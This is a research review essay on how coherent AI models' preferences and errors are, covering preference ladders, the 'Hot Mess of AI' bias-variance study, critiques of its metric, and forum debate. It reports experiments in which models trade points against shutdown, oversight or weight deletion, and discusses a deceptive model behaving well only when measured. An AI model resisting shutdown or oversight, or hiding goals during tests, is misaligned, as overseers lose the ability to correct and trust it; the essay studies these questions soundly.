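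Indifference can't be the general explanation, because models often don't express it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) had models choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Across 14 cases, 17% of human answers went to the less popular patient, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the eight models. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the human figure reflects disagreement between people and the model figures reflect repeated runs of one system. But the models also rarely took an explicit option to express indecision, such as flipping a coin. GPT-4o was among the models tested, and perhaps it treats age and drinking as reasons to choose but not nationality, so whether it gives a neutral answer depends on the subject.

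Another possibility is that a model has no settled comparison between two outcomes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes how people with incomplete preferences appear to reverse their preferences. They first rule out any option that another clearly beats, then pick among the rest by some secondary rule, often partly at random. Someone who saw only the final choices would conclude that the chooser was inconsistent.

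Graded outcomes can help to distinguish indifference from the lack of a settled comparison. If a model is exactly indifferent between a car and $3,000, it should prefer a slightly better car to the money. If it has no settled comparison between cars and money, the better car may not settle the choice either, and incidental wording could decide the choice for several neighbouring versions. Reversals would then cluster around the point where a ladder's versions start to beat the comparison statement. Reversals far from that point, where the model should have a clear favourite, would be stronger evidence of disorder. A breakdown of where the reversals in the ladder experiment fall would be more informative than another average.

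### Penalties and deadlines

Two other experiments gave the models a task and varied the stakes. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) set up a game in which picking 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points, and told the model to maximise its points. In five versions, picking 3 also brought a penalty graded from 0 to 10, such as a period of shutdown, more human oversight, or a chance of the model's weights being deleted. In a sixth, picking 2 brought free time. The researchers tested eight models 50 times at each level. A model that weighed the penalty against the points should pick 3 less often as the penalty grew.

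The level of the stake had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and stake. The researchers classified only five of the 48 as showing a coherent trade-off, 17 as weak and 26 as showing no trade-off. They concluded that current systems lack unified preference structures.

The classification makes the models look more disorderly than they were. In 14 of the 26 combinations without a trade-off, the model made the same choice at every level. The prompt had told it to maximise points, and always picking 3 is a consistent way to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved across the whole range as the threatened restriction on its capabilities grew, one of the largest effects in the study, but its response was classed as "weak" because it was irregular. Small dips caused the same problem in the ladder test. The researchers acknowledge that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary.

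Some patterns are easy to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up the third point once the chance of deletion reached 50%, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave it up at the slightest chance. GPT-4o's behaviour is harder to interpret. When the prompt added that this was the final round, it became much more averse to oversight, and the level at which it would switch fell from 7.3 to 3.8. Oversight matters less when no rounds remain, so a model maximising only future points would have moved the other way. Responsiveness to the stakes did not rise steadily with capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to all six stakes and its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to none, but GPT-4o responded to more of them than the newer GPT-5 did.

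In the other experiment, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) gave models a choice between an investment paying $20,000 in six months and one paying between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts added a deadline of one to five years. Only the six-month option can pay out by then, so a model that respects the deadline must choose it, even if it would otherwise prefer to wait for the larger sum.

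Qwen3-4B, a small four-billion-parameter model, chose the option that could not pay out by the deadline 47% to 53% of the time, which the researchers traced to position bias. Without a deadline, its preference had stayed the same when they swapped the order of the options, so that stability didn't predict sensible choices once a deadline was added. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so by using a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

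The researchers also measured how steeply models discount later rewards. In the usual formula for human discounting, a reward *r* delayed by *t* days is worth *r* / (1 + *kt*) today, so a higher *k* means more impatience. Human participants average a *k* of about 0.013, which makes $100 in 100 days worth about $43 today. The models' *k* values were three to eight times lower, and at a *k* of 0.004 the same reward is worth about $71. Writing out reasoning before answering made a 4-billion-parameter model more impatient and an 8-billion-parameter one more patient.

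### What remains of the trend

The rise in coherence holds up best where one option is plainly better. In the GPT-5.4 family, flawless ladders rise with model size from 24 to 56 to 70 when reasoning is off, and from 64 to 79 to 85 when it is on. Similarly, in the deadline experiment, only the leading commercial models consistently rejected an investment that could not pay out in time. But both tests have something close to a right answer, so they may measure how well a model understands the options more than how settled its values are.

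Newer models also keep their preferences in order on fixed lists, although size no longer seems to add much. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports that a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters reached 93.6% accuracy on held-out choices, close to the 94.4% average of all seven models. The most doubtful part of the claim is that larger models have values that stay in order when the outcomes change. The ladder experiment, which used newer models than the original, found no steady rise with size on that test. This doesn't refute the original trend, because that trend began with models of half a billion parameters and the smallest model in the ladder experiment had 3 billion. Coherence could still rise steeply among very small models and level off well below the size of the leading ones.

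## Repeated-sampling experiments on task errors

Hägele and colleagues gave models the same exam questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires at least 30 times each and compared every attempt with a known target. These comparisons show how models go wrong, which preference questions can't show because they have no right answer.

In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested three commercial reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family of reasoning models in sizes up to 32 billion parameters. These were considered leading models at the time, but newer systems have long since overtaken them.

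| Benchmark | What the model does | Target |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions with four options | The correct option |
| MMLU | Answers general academic questions, here 5,700 of them | The correct option |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs faults in real software, 500 tasks in all | Code that passes every test |
| Model-Written Evals | Answers questions about, for example, being shut down or retrained | The option labelled as safe |

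In the textbook use of bias and variance, a statistician trains a model many times on different data and measures how much the trained copies differ. Here the model stays the same, and the variation comes from the random draw of tokens and, on the two exams, from the example questions and answers that precede the real question. The researchers used ten sets of examples and three attempts with each, so variance on the exams includes sensitivity to the examples as well as chance.

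To check that 30 attempts were enough, the researchers collected 100 from o3-mini on GPQA and recalculated the results from random subsets. Averages across the whole benchmark stabilised by about 30 attempts, but results for individual questions may not have.

### How the error splits

Hägele and colleagues tried three formulas on the exams, of which the Brier score is the easiest to follow. It treats an answer as a list of probabilities, one for each option. The error is the squared distance from the correct list, which has a 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Suppose the right answer is A, and a model picks A in 18 of 30 attempts and B in the other 12. Its average answer is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Bias² is the squared distance of that average from the correct list, which is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. Variance is the average squared distance of the single answers from the model's average,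 which is 0.48. The total error is 0.80, and error-incoherence is 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.6.

Their main results use a formula based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If *f* stands for the probabilities from one attempt and *f̄* for the combined probabilities from all attempts, then

Error = average of −ln *f*(correct option)

Bias² = −ln *f̄*(correct option)

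Variance = average of KL(*f̄* ‖ *f*)

The combined probabilities are the geometric mean of the attempts' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose one attempt gives the right option 80% and a wrong one 20%, and another attempt gives the reverse. The combined probabilities are then 50% each. The error is 0.916, of which 0.693 is bias and 0.223 is variance, so error-incoherence is about 0.24.

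The researchers asked the commercial models to give a probability for every option. This let the models express uncertainty, which should reduce error-incoherence. They report similar results when those models gave only a letter, but the KL formula is poorly suited to single-letter answers. Graham and colleagues found that if the most common letter is correct, the formula counts nearly all the error as variance, no matter how rare the mistakes are.

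The simplest formula scores each answer as right or wrong, but its variance can't simply be summed over an exam. When a model's usual answer is wrong, departing from it can only help, so the formula subtracts the variance on those questions and adds it on the others. The researchers therefore didn't use it to calculate error-incoherence. For the other formulas, they divided the total variance across all questions by the total error, so questions with large errors count for more.

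On SWE-bench the target is a set of unit tests, small programs that check whether the code works. If a test passes in 12 of 30 runs, its error is 0.6, bias² is 0.6² = 0.36, variance is 0.24 and error-incoherence is 0.4, which is also the share of runs that passed. The two numbers always match for a single test, and they match on the Brier score for a single exam question if all the wrong answers are the same. If a model never passes a test, its error on that test is therefore all bias, and a model that passes the test occasionally scores as more incoherent on it.

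### Length of reasoning and action

Error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning or the number of actions in every setting. Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, divided them into equal groups and calculated error-incoherence for each group. For SWE-bench they counted actions, such as running a command, instead of measuring reasoning length. On GPQA, error-incoherence rose along almost the same line for Qwen3 models of every size, even though the larger ones answered more questions correctly. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less.

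The safety questionnaires gave noisier results. The researchers published the multiple-choice results only for question sets with a noticeable trend, so the claim that the pattern holds everywhere is weaker here than on the exams. They also let the models answer freely, without options. Free answers have no single correct wording, so the researchers converted each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how widely the lists scattered. With a few exceptions, the scatter grew with the length of the reasoning. The researchers show one multiple-choice question, about being disconnected, on which Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt, but they chose it because its variance was among the highest.

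Models reason longer about harder questions, and their accuracy was lower in the groups with longer reasoning. Lower accuracy doesn't by itself raise the share of error due to variance. If a model reasons briefly about ten questions, always answers nine correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to the tenth, its accuracy is 90% and its error is all bias. If it reasons at length about ten others and gets each right half the time, its accuracy is 50%, and at least half of its error on the Brier score is variance. So the exam results suggest that on questions with longer reasoning, a larger share of the failures are on questions the model can sometimes solve.

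To separate length from difficulty, the researchers divided the attempts at each question into those shorter and those longer than the median, so both halves contained the same questions. On GPQA, the longer half had much higher error-incoherence for the commercial models and for Qwen3, while accuracy was similar in both halves. Splitting the SWE-bench runs by number of actions gave the same result. This is the best evidence that harder questions don't fully explain the trend, but it doesn't show that extra reasoning causes the incoherence. A model may write more because it has already made a false start.

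### Model size and difficulty

The effect of size is less regular. Hägele and colleagues compared the Qwen3 models on MMLU, grouping the questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter model had reasoned about them. Accuracy improved with size in every group, and fastest on the hardest questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions but stayed flat or rose on the hardest, though the researchers call this rise noisy. The pattern was the same on GPQA.

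Whether error-incoherence rises or falls with model size depends on how fast bias and variance each shrink. Error usually falls as a power law, in proportion to a model's size *N* raised to a negative exponent, and the researchers estimated separate exponents for bias and variance. Suppose a model with one billion parameters has bias² and variance of 0.5 each, and bias² falls as *N*^−0.5. If variance falls faster, as *N*^−0.7, a model with 32 billion parameters has bias² of 0.09 and variance of 0.04, so its error-incoherence is 0.33. If variance falls only as *N*^−0.3, the larger model has variance of 0.18 and error-incoherence of 0.67. Total error falls in both cases. In the Qwen3 results, bias fell at about the same rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the harder questions.

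Part of the rise in error-incoherence on hard questions could come from larger models sometimes answering correctly where smaller ones never do. If a small model always gives the same wrong answer and a large one is right 40% of the time, the large one is better, but its error-incoherence on that question is higher. On easy questions, a larger model may stop making occasional slips, leaving the questions it reliably gets wrong.

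The grouping method may also affect the result. Longer reasoning goes with more scattered errors, so sorting questions by the length of the largest model's reasoning will tend to put those that this particular model answered inconsistently in the hardest group and those it answered consistently in the easiest. Because reasoning lengths correlate imperfectly across the Qwen3 models, this would make the largest model look more incoherent on hard questions and less incoherent on easy ones, which is the observed pattern. Sorting by a different model's reasoning length would show how much of the pattern remains. GPQA has human difficulty ratings, but they were of little use for grouping because reasoning was about equally long in the three hardest categories.

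The researchers repeated the comparison with Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3, which are not reasoning models and had to be prompted to work step by step. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size for Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that Gemma 3 became less incoherent with size in four of the five difficulty groups, and dismisses the rises for Qwen3 as noise. Some answers from Gemma 3 and Llama 3 were unreadable, and the researchers counted each as giving equal probability to every option.

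When Hägele and colleagues fitted one formula to both model size and length, length predicted error-incoherence much better than size. Sohl-Dickstein, replying to critics online, called the link with length "extremely robust" and the link with size "complex". He expects smarter models to make more incoherent errors overall, mainly because people will give them longer tasks.

### Reasoning budgets and averaging

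Reasoning budgets are settings that deliberately control how much a model reasons before it answers. On GPQA, larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Attempts that happened to run long, however, were much less consistent. Both results make sense if unusual length is mostly a sign that the model is struggling.

Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger reasoning budget gives a model more room to go back and correct itself, but companies don't publish how their budgets work. They tried to check the idea with Qwen3 by counting how often its reasoning included the word "Wait", a common sign that a model is reconsidering. On GPQA, the count had no clear relation to error-incoherence. On MMLU, more frequent use of the word was associated with more incoherence.

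In a later experiment, reported in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, having them attempt each problem eight times. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. If a model's wrong answers are three Bs and one C, three of the six possible pairs match, so the chance is 50%.

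Reasoning raised this chance in all ten combinations of benchmark and model size. On 198 GPQA questions, the chance rose from 65% to 77% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 61% to 74% for the 32-billion-parameter model. A model that reasons gets fewer problems wrong, so the two modes might have been failing on different problems. Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. The chance rose again in nine combinations, and the tenth had too few such problems. These results suggest that reasoning doesn't inherently scatter errors, although the measure differs from error-incoherence because it ignores correct answers.

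Forcing a model to reason past its natural stopping point may have a different effect. Althoubi cites an experiment in which this made models' answers more varied and less accurate. Hägele and colleagues mention the same work, but warn that it lengthened the reasoning by inserting the word "Wait", which may not resemble how a model overthinks by itself.

Averaging several answers reduces variance directly. If single attempts have variance *V* and are independent, the average of *E* attempts has variance *V*/*E*. The bias stays the same because every attempt shares it, so

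Error-incoherence = (*V*/*E*) / (Bias² + *V*/*E*)

If bias² and variance are both 0.2, a single answer has an error-incoherence of 0.5, the average of four answers has 0.2, and the average of 32 has 0.03. Hägele and colleagues tested this by collecting 320 attempts from o4-mini at each GPQA question, enough for ten separate averages of 32. Variance fell as 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of answers averaged, as the theory predicts, and error-incoherence fell with it. They add that the method seldom works for agents acting in the world, because actions such as sending an email can't be reset after each attempt.

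A common alternative is to keep the most frequent answer from several attempts. Voting in this way removes scattered mistakes but keeps a wrong answer that the model gives most of the time. Reasoning makes wrong answers agree more, which should make voting less useful. Althoubi found that reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts succeeded, from 37% to 14%. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the two effects roughly cancelled out. With or without reasoning, a vote among eight attempts had an error rate about a quarter lower than a single attempt.

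### A toy optimiser

Sohl-Dickstein says that two of the three settings in *The Hot Mess of AI* show a robust rise in incoherence with intelligence. One is his own 2023 opinion survey and the other is a toy experiment, so neither shows how working language models fail.

In the toy experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that searches for the lowest point of a function. The function was

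*f*(*x*) = ½ (*x* − *b*)ᵀ *A* (*x* − *b*)

This describes a bowl in four dimensions with its lowest point at *b*. The matrix *A* sets the bowl's shape, which the researchers made 50 times more sharply curved in one direction than in another. A hand-written optimiser moved downhill from each of 20,000 random starting points, taking 4,096 steps of fixed length. The researchers wrote every position and the step that followed it as digits and signs. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the digits of the next step. The networks had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters.

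During training, each network saw the optimiser's own positions. In the test, it continued from where its previous step ended, for 2,048 steps, so its mistakes could build on one another. The researchers started each network from 4,096 points and measured how far from the lowest point it ended up.

Error-incoherence rose with the number of steps for every network. Small networks left the correct path early and then stalled, which reduced their variance, so their error-incoherence levelled off at a lower value. Larger networks followed the correct path for longer and finished closer to the minimum. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it consistently over a long series of actions.

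The design weakens that conclusion. The networks always chose the most probable digit, so they would take the same path every time from a given start. The variance must therefore come from differences between starting points, whereas in the language-model experiments it comes from repeated attempts at one task. The hand-written optimiser also can't settle exactly at the lowest point, because its steps are all the same length and it keeps stepping across. Even a perfect imitator would finish slightly to one side or another, depending on where it started. Almost all of its small remaining error would probably count as variance, so some rise in error-incoherence is to be expected as imitation improves.

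*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the small networks miss the target because they lack ability, so their errors show nothing about what a capable system would be inclined to do. Sohl-Dickstein replied that regular relations between error and size in toy systems often hold for much larger models, and that he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. That is a fair defence of measuring small systems, but it holds only if variance in the toy systems is the same kind of thing as variance in large models.

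### Suggested causes and stated limits

Hägele and colleagues did not test why error-incoherence rises, but they suggest two causes. One is that a language model is a dynamical system, meaning one whose next state depends on its current state, and in their view only a vanishingly small fraction of such systems steadily pursue a goal. The other is that a larger model can do more things, which they think makes it harder to keep to one goal. The forum post's objection to the first is that systems that write grammatical English are also a vanishingly small fraction, yet training produces them all the time. Sohl-Dickstein accepted this and said it was the point, since every useful property takes work to train. But if so, the argument gives no reason to expect that training a model to pursue a goal steadily is harder than training it to pursue the right goal.

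Sohl-Dickstein adds that AI companies work hard to reduce the total error of their systems but put no meaningful pressure on how the remaining error divides into bias and variance. That would explain why the split might not follow capability, but it gives no reason to expect either bias or variance to shrink faster.

The other suggested cause is that random errors accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them. This is plausible, but accumulation alone would not raise the random share. Suppose every step adds a systematic error *b* and an independent random error with variance *s*². After *T* steps the bias² is *T*²*b*² and the variance is *Ts*², so

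Error-incoherence = *s*² / (*s*² + *Tb*²)

The random share of the error falls as the task gets longer. With *b* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, it is 0.91 after 10 steps and 0.5 after 100. For the random share to rise, small deviations must grow, or systematic errors must cancel out or stay bounded. Deviations might well grow in a language model, since its later reasoning builds on its earlier reasoning.

The researchers also note that their method needs a clear target, so it can't reveal much about hidden or open-ended goals. They assume that the answer keys contain no mistakes. If a key is wrong, a model that always gives the right answer counts as biased, and such questions would account for more of the measured error as a model's real errors disappear. In a comment under the *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* post, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" had been too broad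 a term and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". The researcher added that the team had not studied whether a model's mistakes within a single transcript are related.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts. The first is the average gap between what a model does and its training objective, and the second is the gap between that objective and what its developers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, where the objective was simply to be right. They worry that if developers train a model on a badly chosen objective, this gap will come to dominate its errors as the model becomes more capable and its variance and failures to meet the objective shrink. The most capable models would then fail in the same way every time.

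## The same task errors under other measures

Hägele and colleagues found that the random share of the error on the hardest exam questions stayed flat or rose as models got larger. Graham and colleagues scored the same raw answers in four other ways and found that larger models were more consistent. They trace the difference to the formula for error-incoherence, whose value can rise simply because a model gets more answers right.

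### How the formula scores single letters

In the size comparisons, each attempt at a question ended in one letter. The formula based on Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) needs probabilities, so the chosen option counts as 1 and the others as 0. The logarithm of 0 is infinite, which Hägele and colleagues avoided by adding 10⁻¹² to every probability. An attempt that misses the right answer therefore costs −ln(10⁻¹²), or about 27.6, and an attempt that finds it costs almost nothing. If *L* stands for 27.6 and *c* for the share of attempts that are correct, the average error is

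Error ≈ (1 − *c*) × *L*

The bias depends on the combined probabilities, which come from averaging the logarithms over all attempts. An option that the model picks in a share *p* of its attempts has an average logarithm of −(1 − *p*) × *L*. This is highest for the model's commonest answer, whose share is *m*. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 makes that answer almost certain, which means raising every logarithm by (1 − *m*) × *L*. The right answer ends up at −(*m* − *c*) × *L*, so

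Bias² ≈ (*m* − *c*) × *L*

Variance is the rest of the error:

Variance ≈ (1 − *m*) × *L*

These results follow from the definitions in *The Hot Mess of AI*, and Graham and colleagues report that they closely match the output of the original code. The approximation is least accurate when two answers are nearly tied, but with four options the error in the bias is at most ln 4, or about 1.4, which is small compared with 27.6.

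If a model answers a question correctly 19 times out of 20, its most common answer is the right one, so *m* and *c* are both 0.95. Its error is 0.05 × *L*, or 1.38. The bias is zero, so all of the error is variance and error-incoherence is 1, the highest possible score. If another model gives the same wrong answer 19 times and the right one once, *m* is still 0.95 but *c* is 0.05. Its variance is also 1.38, but its error is 26.2, so its error-incoherence is about 0.05. The two models score near opposite ends of the scale even though each departs from its usual answer once in 20 attempts.

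The score of 1 is defensible because Hägele and colleagues wanted to distinguish between these two kinds of error. A vote among several attempts would remove nearly all of the first model's mistakes and none of the second's. But few people would call a model that is right 19 times out of 20 a hot mess.

Graham and colleagues also ran the original code on made-up sets of nine answers to a three-option question. The last column shows the Brier formula's result for the same answers.

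| Correct answer A | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence, KL | Error-incoherence, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

The Brier scores are less extreme, but they give the same odd result. A model that is right eight times out of nine still scores as far more incoherent than one that answers at random. So the objection still stands, even though Hägele and colleagues found similar trends with both formulas.

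### Why higher accuracy can raise the score

Hägele and colleagues score a whole exam by adding up the variance over all questions and dividing it by the total error. When answers are single letters, this incoherence score is roughly the number of attempts that differ from the model's most common answer to each question, divided by the number that miss the right answer. A question that a model always gets wrong in the same way adds only to the second number. If a larger model learns to solve such questions, its score can go up even if its answers vary less between attempts.

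The table shows this for two imaginary models that attempt ten questions 20 times each.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions always wrong, with the same answer | 6 | 1 |
| Questions usually right | 4, each 16 times in 20 | 9, each 19 times in 20 |
| Attempts that depart from the commonest answer | 16 | 9 |
| Attempts that miss the right answer | 136 | 29 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.12 | 0.31 |

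With these made-up numbers, the larger model is more accurate and more consistent, but its error-incoherence is more than twice as high. Graham and colleagues argue that this effect alone can produce the reported rise in error-incoherence with model size. The example shows that this is possible, but not how much of the real rise the effect explains.

The effect cannot explain the finding about reasoning length, because accuracy falls on questions with longer reasoning. The number of departures equals error-incoherence multiplied by the number of misses. Both factors rose for Qwen3 on those questions, so the models must have changed their answers more often. The same conclusion follows from comparing short and long attempts at the same questions, where accuracy was similar but error-incoherence was much higher for the long attempts. For the commercial models on GPQA, Hägele and colleagues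 report that variance itself rose with reasoning length under all three of their formulas, and faster than bias.

### Four other measures of the same answers

Graham and colleagues re-scored the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 answers with four common measures of consistency. Suppose a model answers A in 15 of 20 attempts and B in the other five.

- *Entropy* measures how widely the answers spread. It is −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25), or 0.56, and would be 0 if all the answers matched.
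- *Self-disagreement* is the chance that two attempts give different answers. Here 75 of the 190 possible pairs differ, or 39%.
- *Flip rate* is how often an attempt departs from the commonest answer, here 25%.
- *Lapse rate* is how often the model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right. It is 25% if A is correct, and the question doesn't count if A is wrong.

On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures fell from the smallest to the largest model in every family, but error-incoherence was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The four measures also fell on GPQA, both on the full exam and on its hardest fifth.

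The researchers followed Hägele and colleagues in defining the hardest fifth as the questions on which each family's largest model reasoned longest. That choice should favour questions on which the largest model was inconsistent, so the result is stronger because the largest model was still more consistent than the smallest. But the comparison covers only the smallest and largest models in each family, so it doesn't establish that inconsistency falls steadily across the sizes in between.

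The four measures also depend on accuracy, in the opposite direction. A model that is always right gives consistent answers, so its entropy, self-disagreement and flip rate are all zero. If a larger model solves more questions reliably, these measures will fall even if its remaining mistakes are just as scattered. They therefore show that larger models are less erratic overall, but not whether the remaining failures are more random, which is what Hägele and colleagues wanted to know.

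A measure based only on wrong answers, such as the chance that two of them match, would come closer to answering that question. A fair comparison between sizes would have to use questions that both the small and the large model get wrong, since a larger model fails on fewer questions and perhaps on harder ones.

### Runs with probability estimates

The derivation above applies to single-letter answers, but the main results for Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini came from runs in which the model gave a probability for each option. These runs provide evidence about reasoning length but not model size, since the companies don't publish the models' sizes.

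With probabilities, a model that is usually right no longer scores 1 automatically. For example, if a model gives the right one of two options 90% in 19 attempts and 10% in the twentieth, the error is 0.215, the variance is 0.086 and error-incoherence is 0.40. Bias is no longer zero because the model hedges, which adds a little error even when it favours the right answer. If the model instead gives the wrong option 90% in 19 attempts and 10% in the twentieth, the variance is the same but error-incoherence is 0.04. So the objection still holds in a milder form, because a model that is usually right scores much higher than one that is usually wrong, even though their answers vary by the same amount.

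The added 10⁻¹² can also matter in these runs, because a model may give an option a probability of exactly 0. If that option is correct, the attempt's error is 27.6, about 260 times the error of an attempt that gives it 90%. In the averaging experiment with o4-mini, bias fell slightly under the KL formula, although in theory averaging answers leaves it unchanged. Hägele and colleagues attribute the fall to the constant, and they used the Brier score for that experiment in their main text.

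### Contradictions on clear questions

Graham and colleagues think a better test of coherence is whether a model contradicts itself without a good reason. They wrote 175 short questions that should have only one reasonable reading and that either carry high stakes or have a clearly desirable answer. Examples include whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, and what the model would do if it found a way to copy itself onto servers outside its developers' control. Other questions cover the model's tools and motivations, everyday ethics, and beliefs that a flattering assistant might encourage, such as a user's belief that they have healing hands.

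Each model answered every question 20 times in its own words. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as judge, then sorted the 20 replies into groups, putting replies together if one agent could sincerely hold them all. A model that always declined to choose counted as holding one position. The researchers measured the spread by entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the share of replies in each group, and e^*H* is the effective number of positions. This number is 2 when replies split evenly between two positions, and 1.22 when 19 replies agree and one contradicts them.

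Sixteen chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, had an average entropy of 0.06, equivalent to about 1.06 positions per question. A model would get this average if one of its 20 replies conflicted with the others on three questions in ten and all 20 were compatible on the rest. Depending on the model, all 20 replies were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions.

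For contrast, the researchers tested versions of GPT-4.1 that had received extra training on narrow material. The version trained on insecure code had an entropy of 0.89, or about 2.4 positions. It scored 78% on a set of school mathematics problems, against 94% for the original. But a loss of ability can't explain every case, because another version, trained on harmless-looking facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, still scored 95%. That version was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was.

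The judge seems reliable at deciding whether a set of replies contains one position or several. It reached the same verdict 92% of the time when the researchers shuffled the replies, and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with it equally often. Automatically grouping the replies by similarity of meaning gives less convincing support. This method also split 95% of the sets that the judge had split, but it found 6.3 groups per set on average, against the judge's 1.5, so it would have split most sets anyway.

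The study also asked 20 factual questions, such as whether driving barefoot is illegal in the United States, and varied the wording, for example by adding a threat or the offer of a tip. For every frontier model, all 60 replies were compatible on at least 17 of the 20 questions. The narrowly trained models were much less consistent, but most of their variation appeared among replies to the same wording, so it was mostly due to chance rather than pressure.

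Graham and colleagues don't claim to have proved that frontier models are coherent. They designed the test to flag only glaring contradictions, and they acknowledge that developers train chat models to give the desired answer to many such questions. Twenty samples can also miss rare contradictions. If a model contradicts itself in 5% of its replies, 20 samples will include no contradiction 36% of the time.

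The study conflicts less with *The Hot Mess of AI* than its framing suggests. The researchers turned reasoning off for most models that have it and set it low for the other three, so they did not test long reasoning, where Hägele and colleagues found the most randomness.

### Ambiguity as a cause of varied answers

A coherent model may answer an ambiguous question differently each time because it interprets the question differently. In the shutdown experiment that Graham and colleagues cite, clearer instructions removed most of the behaviour that had looked like self-preservation, which shows how easily the effects of ambiguity can be mistaken for a motive.

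The same thing can happen in a task with a fixed target. Suppose a bug report includes the instruction to "ignore empty entries". A programmer could delete the entries or keep them but leave them out of the total, and the hidden tests accept only the second reading. A model that chooses the second reading in 60% of runs has an error of 0.4 and a variance of 0.24, so its error-incoherence is 0.6. Every run followed a sensible reading, but most of the error counts as random under this measure.

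Hägele and colleagues assume that the tasks contain no such noise. Exam writers try to remove ambiguity, so the assumption is safer for GPQA and MMLU than for the safety questionnaires, where a model must choose between two statements about a hypothetical situation. Claude Sonnet 4 kept switching its answer to a question about being disconnected. Its values might be unstable, but it might also be that neither option fitted or that the question left out something the answer depended on. Adding a neutral option or allowing a free reply would help to distinguish these explanations.

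Ambiguity could also account for part of the length trend, because a long task has more points where the instructions leave something unspecified. Graham and colleagues didn't test this, because their questions were deliberately short. Researchers could clarify the instructions for a set of long tasks, repeat the runs and measure how much of the variance remains.

### Arguments on the forums

Much of the early criticism came from readers of LessWrong, an online forum for discussing AI risk. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper and its publicity switch between a technical and an everyday meaning of "incoherence". A commenter compared this to a mistake described in a 1976 essay, where researchers name a piece of mathematics after something familiar in human minds, run experiments on the mathematics, and then announce discoveries about the familiar thing.

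Both sides conceded points. The researcher who had conceded that "coherence" was too broad a term also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the accompanying blog post, which he said the team had put together much more hastily than the paper, but he defended the paper. The critic first claimed that coherence increased with model size in almost every experiment, then called that claim sloppy and changed it to "remained unchanged or increased" in most experiments.

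Sohl-Dickstein and the critic disagreed on whether a high random share of error is reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein thought the critic's own example, a model with tiny bias and somewhat larger variance, would be a much better position to be in. If such a model pursued a goal that nobody had trained into it, the goal would vary between copies and over time. The critic replied to another commenter that a deceptive model could look "incoherent" but friendly while researchers were measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein held that a deceptive model would count as biased, because it consistently brings about an outcome that people don't want. That is true if the measurements include the occasions when the model acts on its goal, but if it behaves well in every test, they will record only its ordinary mistakes.

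One commenter offered a better argument for the paper's relevance. A highly capable model with a wrong goal would usually know the best way to pursue it and have little reason to act at random, so its failures should be consistent. If a model's failures are mostly random, that is some evidence that it isn't this kind of model. The commenter thought a fair summary would call the results "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

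Another objection was that random behaviour is sometimes best. A good poker player varies her play so that opponents can't predict it, and a writer may want a different draft each time. This would matter if someone applied the method to games or fiction, but the tasks in *The Hot Mess of AI* do not reward variety. The software tasks also allow for some variety, since two different repairs that pass the same tests count as the same result.

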